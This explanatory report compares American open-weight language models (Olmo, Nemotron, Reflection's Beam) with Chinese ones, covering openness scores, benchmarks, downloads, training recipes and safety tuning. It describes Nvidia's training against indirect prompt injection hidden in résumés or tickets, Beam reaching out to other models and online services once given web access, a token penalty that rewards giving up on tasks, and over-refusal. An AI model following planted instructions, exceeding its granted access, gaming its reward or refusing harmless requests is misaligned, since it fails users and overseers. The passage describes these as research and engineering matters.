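# American open models built to compete with China's: Olmo, Nemotron and Reflection AI

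## What makes a model open, and why American groups set out to answer China

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Since 2025 Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have made most of the strongest ones, while the leading American laboratories have offered their best systems only through paid services. Three American organisations offer open alternatives. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, develops the Olmo models, and the chipmaker Nvidia develops Nemotron. Reflection AI, a startup, raised $2 billion in October 2025 and released its first model, Beam, a year later.

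These groups release quite different things under the word "open". A large language model is a network of numerical parameters, also called weights, that predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. Developers set the weights in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse some requests. Someone who downloads only the finished weights gets the result of both stages, but not the training text, code or checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

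Many of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. Nemotron 3 Ultra has about 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, as the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reported in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026). The active parameters largely determine the cost of running the model, but the whole model has to fit in memory, which limits who can run it.

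### Degrees of openness

Users can reach the most closed models only through an API (application programming interface), which means they send text to the developer's servers and get text back. They can build products this way, but they cannot inspect the model, and the developer can change it, raise its price or withdraw it.

An open-weight release publishes the model's parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately, study its internals and fine-tune it (continue its training on their own data). Because the weights do not show what text the model learned from, outsiders can test its behavior but mostly have to guess at the causes.

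A fully open model comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as its weights. Outsiders can inspect what went into it and, if they can pay for the computing, rebuild it from scratch. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by Nathan Lambert, who worked on the model at Ai2, gives an example of why researchers care. Several experiments had trained Alibaba's Qwen models by reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the mathematics results raised the suspicion that benchmark questions were already in the pretraining data. Nobody outside Alibaba can check, because that data is private. With Olmo, a researcher can search the training data for the questions.

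The licence determines what users may legally do with whatever they receive. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences permit nearly everything, including commercial use. Other licences require users to credit the developer, and some forbid commercial use.

Artificial Analysis combines these distinctions into a single score, the Openness Index. A model can earn up to 6 points for availability, split evenly between access to the weights and the terms of their licence. It can earn up to 12 more for transparency, with up to 3 each for access to the training data, the licence on that data, disclosure of the training methods, and release of the training code. Each of the two data scores is an average across pretraining and post-training. The company then converts the total out of 18 to a score out of 100.

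Olmo 3 earns 16 of the 18 points, for a score of 89, the highest on the index. A few other fully open families, such as the Swiss Apertus models, have the same score. Olmo 3 loses 2 points only because some of its data requires attribution. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores 83, the same as Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Nemotron 3 Super in March. Nvidia publishes a substantial part of its training data, but not all.

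Ordinary open-weight models score much lower. In the index's specification, Artificial Analysis gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models released in August 2025, full marks for its licence and nothing for data at either stage. DeepSeek V3.2, a leading Chinese model when the index launched, also gets nothing for data but earns 2 points out of 3 for describing its methods. A model with full marks for availability and none for transparency would score 33. The research group Epoch AI also classifies Google's Gemma 4 as an open-weight model.

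A model with a high openness score is not automatically a better choice. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the index, it acknowledged that competition, safety and legal limits on data can all be reasons not to release everything. Openness also doesn't show how good a model is, and the American groups have a harder time competing on quality.

### Who leads, and by which measure

China's lead looks different in capability than in adoption. The table shows capability scores from November 2026 on the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and factual knowledge. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Open Source Models*, except Nemotron 3 Ultra's, which comes from Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B*.

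| Model | Developer | Country | Score | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 47 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Hy4 | Tencent | China | 35 | 774 billion | 50 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 32 | 552 billion | 16 billion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 32 | 753 billion | 40 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | US | 31 | 594 billion | 17 billion |
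| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI | US | 18 | 501 billion | 23 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | US | 14 | 120 billion | 12 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | US | 12 | 550 billion | 55 billion |

The highest-ranked American model is Inkling 2 Small, from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines, which is not one of the three groups. It is within a point of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's entries. Most of the gap at the top is due to one model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly five times as many parameters as Inkling 2 Small. American models do worse in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, which ranks models on a broader estimate of general capability. All twelve models it lists come from Chinese developers.

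Model rankings change fast. In June 2026 Nemotron 3 Ultra was the most capable American open-weight model. It scored 47.7 on the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index then in use, ahead of Gemma 4 31B (39.2) and gpt-oss-120b (33.3) but about 6 points behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Its score is now 12 because Artificial Analysis has since replaced the tests with harder ones, but its rank has also fallen, to the bottom quarter of large open-weight models. Lambert had written in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* that the US "could very well have the smartest open models again in 2026", but as of November it did not.

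The United States trails China only in open models. On Epoch AI's capability index, with data up to June 2026, OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 152.7, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, by then ten months old, scored 140.6. American companies can build the strongest models but have mostly chosen not to release them openly.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the fullest adoption figures, covering about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. In March 2025 American models had 177 million cumulative downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. Chinese models moved ahead in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads to American models' 723 million. They had already taken the lead in quality in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 put them ahead on Arena, a site where people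 compare anonymous answers side by side.

Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. The other Chinese developers have roughly 208 million combined, far fewer than the Americans. Models under 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of all downloads. Moonshot and Z.ai, which do well in the capability table, have only a modest share. So the download figures mostly show that Alibaba supplies the small, cheap models developers use by default, not that it builds the most capable one.

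Chinese models were also the starting point for 70% of the fine-tuned or otherwise adapted models that appeared on Hugging Face in February 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese models' share of open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, rather than Qwen, led on OpenRouter.

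Downloads are a crude measure of use. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files, so automated software tests inflate the numbers, while a company that copies a model once and serves millions of people from it counts as a single download. To make fairer comparisons, they divide a model's downloads at a given age by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. gpt-oss-120b had 20 times as many downloads as its benchmark after 180 days, and Nemotron 3 Super had 11 times as many after 60, while DeepSeek V3.2 never matched its benchmark. These results suggest that American models can attract users in their own size class. Total downloads for the newer American entrants remain small, at 30.7 million for Nvidia and 14.8 million for Ai2 by late March 2026.

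The reasons users choose Chinese models are harder to establish. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, because people default to whichever model is best. Price and licence terms matter too. Another suspected reason is over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

### The case for an American answer, and the reply

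In August 2025 Lambert launched The ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, which grew out of his idea for an "American DeepSeek Project". According to its founding appeal, at least five Chinese laboratories had open models that matched or beat the best American one. The appeal called for several American laboratories devoted to open models, each with at least 10,000 leading-edge chips. It argued that fundamental research needs open models, that American companies stand to lose market share, and that the United States should secure its own supply of AI technology. Lambert was not neutral, since Ai2 is one of the laboratories that would benefit.

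Some evidence for the argument about supply has since appeared. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service chatbots. It also cites a rough estimate by a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80% of American startups build on Chinese base models. The figure is one investor's impression, not a survey result, and is weak evidence of the actual share. The dependence extends to model development. Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the final training phase of its first Inkling model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The Inkling model was the leading American open-weight model when it was released in July 2026.

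Luong adds that if most of the world builds on Chinese models, the United States may lose influence over the technical conventions and norms that later systems follow. The Trump administration had made a similar point in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged open-source and open-weight models partly because they could become global standards in business and academic research. Luong also raises security concerns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones, and Chinese models may censor political topics to satisfy domestic rules. Lambert wrote that scientists dislike judging a model by its country of origin, but that many companies with sensitive data do so.

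Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Reflection AI, Microsoft and Meta, argues that open weights widen access to AI, keep prices down through competition and free customers from dependence on a single provider. The signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it sells the chips they run on.

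Almost everything in that letter is equally true of Chinese weights, which is the best reply to the case for a specifically American response. A company in Ohio can download Qwen, fine-tune it, and run it on its own servers without sending data to China. Luong's privacy concern therefore applies only to models that Chinese companies host. Alibaba also cannot take back the downloaded file, so it cannot cut the company off from a model already in use.

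The reply is weaker on other points. Running a model locally does not remove vulnerabilities or political censorship that it acquired in training. Fine-tuning may reduce them, but it is hard to know what to look for without the training data. Not everyone can run the best models, either. Even at one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory, the full capacity of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most users will therefore rent access from a hosting company, though that company can be American.

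Users who download an open model also have no guarantee that the developer will release its successor openly. Alibaba did not release the 32-billion-parameter base model of its Qwen3 generation, probably for competitive reasons in Lambert's view, and Epoch AI lists the larger Qwen3.7-Max as available only through an API. American suppliers can change course too. Meta, whose Llama models once dominated open AI, offered its Muse Spark model of April 2026 only through an API. Having several suppliers protects users, ideally including one that publishes enough for others to continue the work, which is a reason to support fully open models more than American ones.

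Ai2 started Olmo to give researchers a language model they could study in full, not to respond to China. It released the first Olmo models in February 2024, ten months before DeepSeek V3 took the lead on Arena. Nvidia was also publishing Nemotron models in 2024. The Chinese lead gave both projects a new political argument and a larger audience. Reflection AI, by contrast, raised its $2 billion when that lead was already clear.

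## Olmo and Nemotron: models released with their data and recipes

Ai2 and Nvidia both publish far more than their models' weights, but for different users. Ai2's small Olmo 3 models, with 7 billion (7B) and 32 billion (32B) parameters, are for researchers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, is for companies that run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Both families draw a good deal on Chinese models, which complicates the idea that they are an American alternative.

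### How Ai2 trained Olmo 3

Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025 and Olmo 3.1 on 12 December. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe six stages of training in the technical report, *Olmo 3*. Both sizes are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

Pretraining took most of the time. Ai2 trained the 7B model on 5.9 trillion tokens and the 32B model on 5.5 trillion, drawn from web pages, code and academic PDFs. Mid-training then used only 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material, including mathematics, code, question answering and some worked reasoning, but it raised the 32B model's average from 48 to 70 on mathematics tests and from 30 to 40 on coding tests.

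Long-context training then increased the number of tokens the model could handle at once from 8,000 to about 65,000. This stage used 50 billion training tokens for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B. Too many long documents hurt the model's other abilities. In a short trial, a mix with two thirds long documents lowered scores on general tests by 2.5 points, while a mix with one third lowered them by 0.8. The finished 32B base model still scored somewhat worse after this stage, and its mathematics average fell back to 61.

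Post-training produced several versions. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Olmo 3 RL-Zero is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so researchers can study that step by itself.

For the Think models, Ai2 began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. It collected about 2.25 million examples, and Chinese models wrote most of the reasoning in them. Alibaba's QwQ-32B supplied most of the mathematics and code, and DeepSeek R1 supplied the chat and safety answers. Ai2 then filtered out examples with too many Chinese characters or with Chinese political values in the reasoning.

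Preference tuning shows the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. Ai2 treated answers from Qwen 3 32B as better and answers from Qwen 3 0.6B as worse, without having anyone judge the 200,000 pairs. When Ai2 trained an early 7B model to imitate the Qwen 3 32B answers directly, its average score dropped from 70.3 to 64.5. Training on the contrast between the two Qwen models' answers instead raised it to 72.9. Olmo apparently had nothing more to gain from imitating the better answers, but could still learn from how they differed from the worse ones.

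The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. A program compares mathematics answers with a reference, runs code against tests, and checks whether a response obeys instructions about things like format. For general chat, Qwen 3 32B acts as a judge and gives a score between 0 and 1. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the training credits each answer with its reward minus the group's average:

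A = r − mean(r)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Ai2 drops any group in which every answer gets the same reward, because the model learns nothing from it.

Ai2 publishes the data for every stage, along with intermediate checkpoints, training logs and the code for training and evaluation. For pretraining, it released the exact mix it used, the 9-trillion-token pool it drew from, and a 150-billion-token sample for groups with less computing power.

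At least one outside group has shown that Olmo's recipe works by repeating it, which nobody outside Alibaba could do with Qwen's. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Google rebuilt the 7B model on Google's own chips. They repeated pretraining and mid-training and matched Ai2's results on held-out tests.

### How close Olmo comes to Qwen

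The table shows scores from Ettinger and colleagues for the Think models and for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models of similar size.

| Test | Olmo 3 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 75.2 | 86.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 76.0 | 80.1 | 88.3 | 66.5 | 85.2 |
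| IFBench (following instructions) | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 | 41.6 | 37.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 77.8 | 85.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 | 52.1 | 60.5 |

At 32B, Olmo 3.1 and Qwen 3 are close. Qwen 3 leads on nine of the 16 capability tests in the comparison and Olmo 3.1 on seven, although Ai2 used only about a sixth as many training tokens. Alibaba's later Qwen 3 VL 32B beats Olmo 3.1 on 11 of the 16. Olmo's biggest lead is in following instructions, partly because its reinforcement learning prompts included constraints from IFEval, one of the two instruction tests, and from a training set made for the other, IFBench.

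The gap is wider between the smaller models, especially in knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues think this is mainly because Alibaba used distillation, training its small Qwen 3 models to imitate a larger one. Ai2 has no larger Olmo for its small models to imitate.

Ai2 made Olmo 3.1 Think by continuing the same reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs (the chips used to train AI models), going from 750 training steps to 2,300. The model gained about 4 points on logic puzzles, 5 or 6 on AIME 2025 and 20 on IFBench. Coding scores barely changed, and chat scores fell by 5 points. Scores were still rising, but Ai2 stopped because it had run out of computing power.

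The extra training added about 8% to the cost of training the model. Ai2 estimates that the original 32B Think model cost $2.75 million to train, based on 56 days on 1,024 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, the additional run cost about $226,000. Neither figure includes the experiments that produced the recipe. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. If that were true of Olmo 3, the whole project would have cost about $15 million.

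### Ai2's funding and the missing successor

Ai2 now has much more to spend because the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded it $152 million in 2025 to build open AI infrastructure for science. Nvidia contributed $77 million of that. Ai2 leads the project with four universities, and in May 2026 Ai2 brought a new cluster of Nvidia's B300 systems online.

The money has not yet produced a new flagship. Ai2 announced no successor to Olmo 3.1 32B, now a year old, between August and November 2026. It has instead released research models and tools. Olmo Hybrid, from earlier in the year, combines ordinary attention with a way of processing text that needs less computation, and in some cases it matches earlier models with about half as much training data. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November, presents five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that researchers can study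 on modest hardware.

Olmo-core 3, the training software Ai2 released in October, is the best clue to what comes next. Wiggers (2026) explains in *Introducing Olmo-core 3* that it can train mixture-of-experts models with up to trillions of parameters and is one of the systems behind the next generation of Olmo. The next Olmo may well be a mixture-of-experts model, then, and much larger than 32B. Until it appears, Ai2 has nothing to compete with the largest Chinese models.

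### How Nvidia built Nemotron 3 Ultra

Nvidia has aimed for larger models. It released Nemotron 3 Ultra on 4 June 2026. Most of the model's unusual design choices make it faster to run.

In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, attention layers compare each new token with all the earlier ones. This becomes slow and takes a lot of memory when an agent works for hours. Ultra replaces many of those layers with Mamba layers, which update a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens. It keeps some attention layers because a summary can lose details that the model needs later. Ultra also compresses each token's representation to a quarter of its size before sending it to the experts, the specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts model. According to NVIDIA, this allows four times as many experts with the same computing resources. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 512 experts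 and uses 22 of them for a given token.

Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), also describes pretraining the model on 20 trillion tokens with most of the calculations in 4-bit numbers rather than the usual 16-bit. Lower precision saves memory and time but introduces rounding errors. To measure their effect, Nvidia took copies of the model at three points in training and continued training each one in 16-bit. The effect was small, with prediction error differing from the original run's by less than 0.4% on average.

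The training went wrong twice. At around 8 trillion tokens the model's errors began to climb, and Nvidia traced the problem to a shortcut in how it added up updates to the output layer. The errors climbed again at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching to 16-bit numbers didn't help, and Nvidia never found the cause. It went back to an earlier checkpoint, began lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) ahead of schedule, and settled for 20 trillion tokens. Companies rarely publish failures like these, and knowing about them could save another developer a lot of money.

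After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Nvidia trained more than ten specialist copies of the model. They included teachers for software engineering, office work, web search and competitive programming. It then combined their skills in a single student model. The student writes an answer, and the teacher for that subject scores each token:

score = log p(teacher) − log p(student)

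Here p is the probability each model gives to the token, so the score is positive where the teacher would have been more likely than the student to write it. The student gets feedback on every token instead of one reward for a whole answer.

This worked best on agent tasks. On Terminal Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the student's score rose from 44.5 to 54.0, passing its teacher's 50.0. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, its score rose only from 25.6 to 26.7, against the teacher's 32.1. Nvidia suspects that the student rarely produces the kind of reasoning these questions need, so the teacher has little useful reasoning to score.

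When it was released, Ultra was ahead only of other American open-weight models. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it as far faster than its competitors but outside the top tier in performance. Nvidia's own figures mostly support this. Ultra is about level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, run below its highest reasoning setting, on competition mathematics (88.6 against 88.0) and coding (89.0 against 89.8), but well behind it on Humanity's Last Exam (26.7 against 34.5).

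The case for Ultra therefore rests on speed. In Nvidia's tests, Ultra produced 4.8 times as much output as Kimi K2.6 and 5.9 times as much as GLM-5.1 on the same chips. Nvidia ran Ultra on its own serving software and the other models on a different program, so the software may account for part of the difference.

Ultra's training also relied heavily on the models it competes with. DeepSeek V4 Pro generated the science and mathematics reasoning for one of its most important teacher models. Models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba generated many of the other post-training examples, although OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b generated the competitive programming examples. Users don't need anything from China to run or adapt Olmo and Nemotron, but both developers have relied on Chinese laboratories to keep releasing strong models and would have to find other teacher models if the releases stopped.

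### Nemotron 3.5 and the plan for Nemotron 4

In October 2026 Nvidia used Ultra to improve its smaller models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) introduces two models. Super has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and also accepts images and video. Lightning is a text model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Nvidia started from its existing models of those sizes and trained each for 1 trillion tokens to imitate the next larger Nemotron 3 model.

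The new Super solves 51.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, which is more than Ultra, a model with over four times as many active parameters. Super was also slightly ahead of Ultra in the Intelligence Index from November. Nvidia also reports that Super produces about 1.9 times as much output as Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash-Next on the same hardware. Nvidia has therefore made its models cheaper to run, but they still trail the best Chinese ones.

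For Nemotron 4, Nvidia has brought other AI companies together in the Nemotron Coalition. Sharing the work could improve the models' quality, which has been harder for Nvidia to raise than their speed.

### What Nvidia publishes, and why

Nvidia announced the family in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) and promised to release all the weights, more than 10 trillion tokens of data and the training recipes. For Ultra, it has published the base model, two versions of the finished model and the reward model that scored its chat answers. The release also includes new pretraining datasets, a collection of post-training data and the environments for reinforcement learning. Nvidia distributes Ultra under OpenMDW, a permissive licence for AI models (NVIDIA, 2026).

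The missing part of the data probably includes material that Nvidia bought or keeps for itself. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* mentions science problems from an internal proprietary dataset and difficult search tasks from commercial data vendors. Nvidia's list of Ultra releases also includes no intermediate checkpoints or specialist teacher models. Outsiders can learn a great deal from the recipe, but they can't rebuild the model exactly, as they can with Olmo.

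The published data is still useful for judging Nvidia's claims. For example, Nvidia reports that Ultra's base model scores 50 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, against 43 for Kimi K2's. But the pretraining data includes synthetic questions modelled on the training sections of public benchmarks. In an experiment on another Nemotron model, adding such questions raised the GPQA score from 31 to 42. Nvidia left out the test questions, so this isn't cheating, but it makes the comparison less impressive.

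Nvidia presents Nemotron to businesses as an efficient way to build specialised agents, and it also presents its open models as a public good. In Ai2's announcement of the new cluster, Jack Wells, Nvidia's director of higher education and research computing, said science needs accessible infrastructure for the benefits of AI to spread widely.

The obvious commercial explanation is that free models help Nvidia sell chips, especially to companies that follow the training recipe. The details fit this well. Ultra's 4-bit format suits Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, Nvidia measures the model's speed on them, and its training data includes about 100,000 examples of programming in CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips. The Ai2 cluster that Nvidia helped fund also runs on Nvidia hardware.

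Still, selling chips can't fully explain why Nvidia builds open models, because Chinese open models run on its chips too and their success also brings it customers. Nvidia has a stronger reason to build its own if it worries that Chinese developers will switch to other hardware and take their users with them, or if it wants to learn what future chips need by training large models itself. Open recipes don't tie anyone to Nvidia's chips either, since Google rebuilt Olmo on its own.

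Judging by the evidence, I think Nvidia releases Nemotron largely for commercial reasons, as most companies do with their open-source projects, but the releases are still useful.

### How the two families learn to refuse

Ai2 does most of Olmo's safety tuning during supervised fine-tuning. For the 32B Think model, it used about 86,000 safety prompts, just under 4% of the examples, from three public datasets. CoCoNot covers requests that a model should decline, including ones that aren't dangerous. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain harmful requests, some of them disguised. They also contain harmless requests, some of which look harmful, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse anything with an alarming word.

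DeepSeek R1 generated the answers to these prompts, so Olmo first learned what to refuse from a Chinese model. The preference pairs include about 12,000 more safety prompts, roughly 6% of the total. Ai2 again assumed that the larger Qwen model gave the better answer. Olmo therefore learns to prefer a more capable model's way of handling a risky request, which is usually but not necessarily safer.

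Olmo's average score on safety tests rose during reinforcement learning, even though that stage had no safety prompts or separate safety reward. The judge that scored chat answers may have rewarded sensible refusals along with other good answers, but Ettinger and colleagues did not test this.

Ai2 tested whether safety data makes a model worse at other things. In a small experiment, adding it to a basic training mix raised the average across nine tests from 39.2 to 40.9. Chat scores improved a lot, while scores on the two coding tests fell by about 2 and 4 points. The experiment is weak evidence about a full-sized model, but it gave no sign that safety data does much harm to other abilities.

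Nvidia started with about 45,000 English safety examples from its earlier Super model. It assigned each prompt a policy for how to respond, and generated reasoning about the safety guidelines to come before each answer. For Ultra, it translated the examples into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese, then translated them back into English and discarded those whose meaning had changed. The final set has about 135,000 examples, compared with 3.5 million for competitive programming.

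Safety was also part of Ultra's reinforcement learning, and one of the specialist teachers deals with indirect prompt injection, a danger particular to agents. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a résumé or a support ticket. Nvidia had one model rewrite the hidden instructions until another model followed them, and kept only the attacks that worked. The reward comes from a simple check of whether the agent used the attacker's chosen tool in the intended way. The agent should still finish the user's task, so this training doesn't teach it to refuse users' requests.

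Ai2 and Nvidia also offer guard models for screening prompts and responses. Ai2's WildGuard, from 2024, flags harmful prompts and responses and detects refusals. Nvidia's guard models include Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard, which it built on a Meta model. These are separate downloads, and anyone who runs Olmo or Nemotron can leave them out.

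## Reflection AI: from a $2 billion promise to Beam

When Reflection AI promised to build an American rival to DeepSeek, it had never released a language model. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both former Google DeepMind researchers, founded the company in March 2024 and began with AI for programming. An early product, the agent Asimov, ran on other companies' models, according to AI Engineer's *RL for Autonomous Coding*.

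### The promise of October 2025

Reflection raised $2 billion in October 2025 at a valuation of $8 billion. Particle News reported that about $800 million of that came from Nvidia. In a statement quoted by eeNews Europe, Reflection said it already had a platform that could train large mixture-of-experts models "at frontier scale". It aimed to release an open-weight model in early 2026 that would compete with the best. It planned to publish the weights but keep its datasets and full training pipeline private, so that it had something to sell to businesses and governments. This plan was closer to DeepSeek's releases than to Ai2's.

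Reflection AI gives two main reasons for openness. It writes on its website that staying open keeps the power of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from being "captured by a few". In a mission statement quoted in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026), it also argues that open systems are safer because more researchers can find their vulnerabilities and improve their safeguards. When it announced the funding, Reflection promised to evaluate its models' risks before release and to work on protections against misuse.

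The safety argument is reasonable for flaws that outsiders can find and the developer can then fix. It is weaker for misuse, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. This protects criminals as well as companies that rely on Qwen. If someone finds a way to get dangerous help from a closed model, the company can block the method or close the user's account. Reflection could release a safer version of an open model, but anyone could keep the old one or fine-tune the refusals away.

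Because Reflection keeps its training data private, its safety argument is a better case for Ai2's kind of openness than for its own.

### A late model and a much larger company

Reflection did not release a model in early 2026. In an interview in *Inside Reflection* (Heath, 2026), Antonoglou said the company hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" later that year. Reflection released the weights on October 16, 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had given a median release date of late January 2027 and only a 10% chance of release by October 15, 2026.

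Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. In March 2026 Reflection raised another round that valued it at $25 billion before the new money, and it grew from roughly 60 people to about 230 in a year, according to FutureSearch. In May it agreed to supply models to the US Departments of Energy and War.

Reflection signed two large computing deals in 2026, one for $6.3 billion with SpaceX in June for Nvidia chips at the Colossus 2 data center, and one for $1 billion with the cloud provider Nebius in July. FutureSearch puts the SpaceX rent at roughly $150 million a month, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. At that rate, the $2 billion from October 2025 would cover about 13 months of rent. Reflection will need more investment or a lot of revenue from a model that anyone can download for free.

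### How Reflection built Beam

Reflection previewed Beam on October 5, with early access for a small group of users, and released the weights eleven days later under the Apache 2.0 licence. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts and uses 8 at a time, and the design largely follows DeepSeek's.

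Beam can handle up to a million tokens at once. To reduce the computing required, five out of every six attention layers attend to only the last 512 tokens, and the sixth attends to the full context. Nvidia used Mamba layers in Nemotron 3 Ultra for the same reason.

Pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which only 13.7 trillion were unique, because it repeated its most valuable data. Code, science and mathematics made up about 59% of the total. Much of this material came from web pages that developers often discard. Reflection found that a standard set of quality filters would have removed 80% to 88% of its technical web text, about 1.8 trillion tokens. It instead sorted pages by subject first and wrote separate filters for each subject.

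Reflection tested proposed changes to the recipe on a series of smaller models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It measured each change by its compute efficiency:

CE = (computing the old recipe would need to reach the same error) ÷ (computing the new recipe used)

A change that let a model reach a given prediction error with 100 units of computing, when the old recipe needed 110, would have a CE of 1.10. Reflection treated differences below 5% as noise, and accepted a change only if it helped reliably across model sizes without making training less stable. The finished base model performed about as well as expected from the small models' results.

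### Teaching a model to be brief

Reflection used at least 70% more chip time for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Over four weeks on about 10,500 GB300s, the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in software engineering, mathematics, office work and other areas. This took about 60 times the GPU-hours that Ai2 used for the extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1.

The model made as many as 110,000 attempts at once. Training was asynchronous, so some chips could keep producing attempts while others updated the weights. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, scores were still rising with more computing when the run ended.

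*Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Beam improved at browsing the web during a phase in which Reflection set it no browsing tasks. Once it had web access, Beam also began sending questions to other language models and using online services to read text in images. This can be useful, but Pogorelec advises companies to log it before giving Beam network access.

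Reflection also penalised Beam for using unnecessary tokens. In *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), Antonoglou explained that with a naive penalty, a model "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up takes fewer tokens than doing the work.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model earns 1 point for solving a task and loses 0.1 points for every 10,000 tokens:

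reward = (1 if solved, otherwise 0) − 0.1 × (tokens ÷ 10,000)

If the model uses 30,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds one time in five, its average reward is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. It would get about 0 by giving up immediately, so training pushes it to give up. If it succeeds four times in five, its average reward is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so trying is clearly better than giving up, and the model can increase its reward by finding shorter solutions.

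Antonoglou's answer was to do a lot of reinforcement learning, so that the model learned to solve tasks and be brief at the same time. More training probably isn't enough by itself, since a model that has already stopped attempting tasks has no successes to learn from. The size of the penalty must matter too. Antonoglou also told Marshall that a model loses nothing by giving shorter answers. Training a second copy of Beam without the penalty and comparing the two models' scores would test that.

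### What a finished task costs

Reflection wants buyers to compare the cost of a finished task rather than the price of a token. In Marshall's hypothetical example, one model charges $1 per million tokens and needs 30,000 tokens to fix a bug, which costs 3 cents. Another charges $2 per million but needs only 10,000 tokens, so the same fix costs 2 cents.

Buyers couldn't make this calculation for Beam when it came out. Reflection had not yet set a price for its own hosted service, which was free during a public beta, and hosting companies set their own prices. Instead, Reflection said that Beam matched Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests with three to four times less computing. It estimated the computing with a formula:

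computing ≈ 2 × active parameters × average tokens generated

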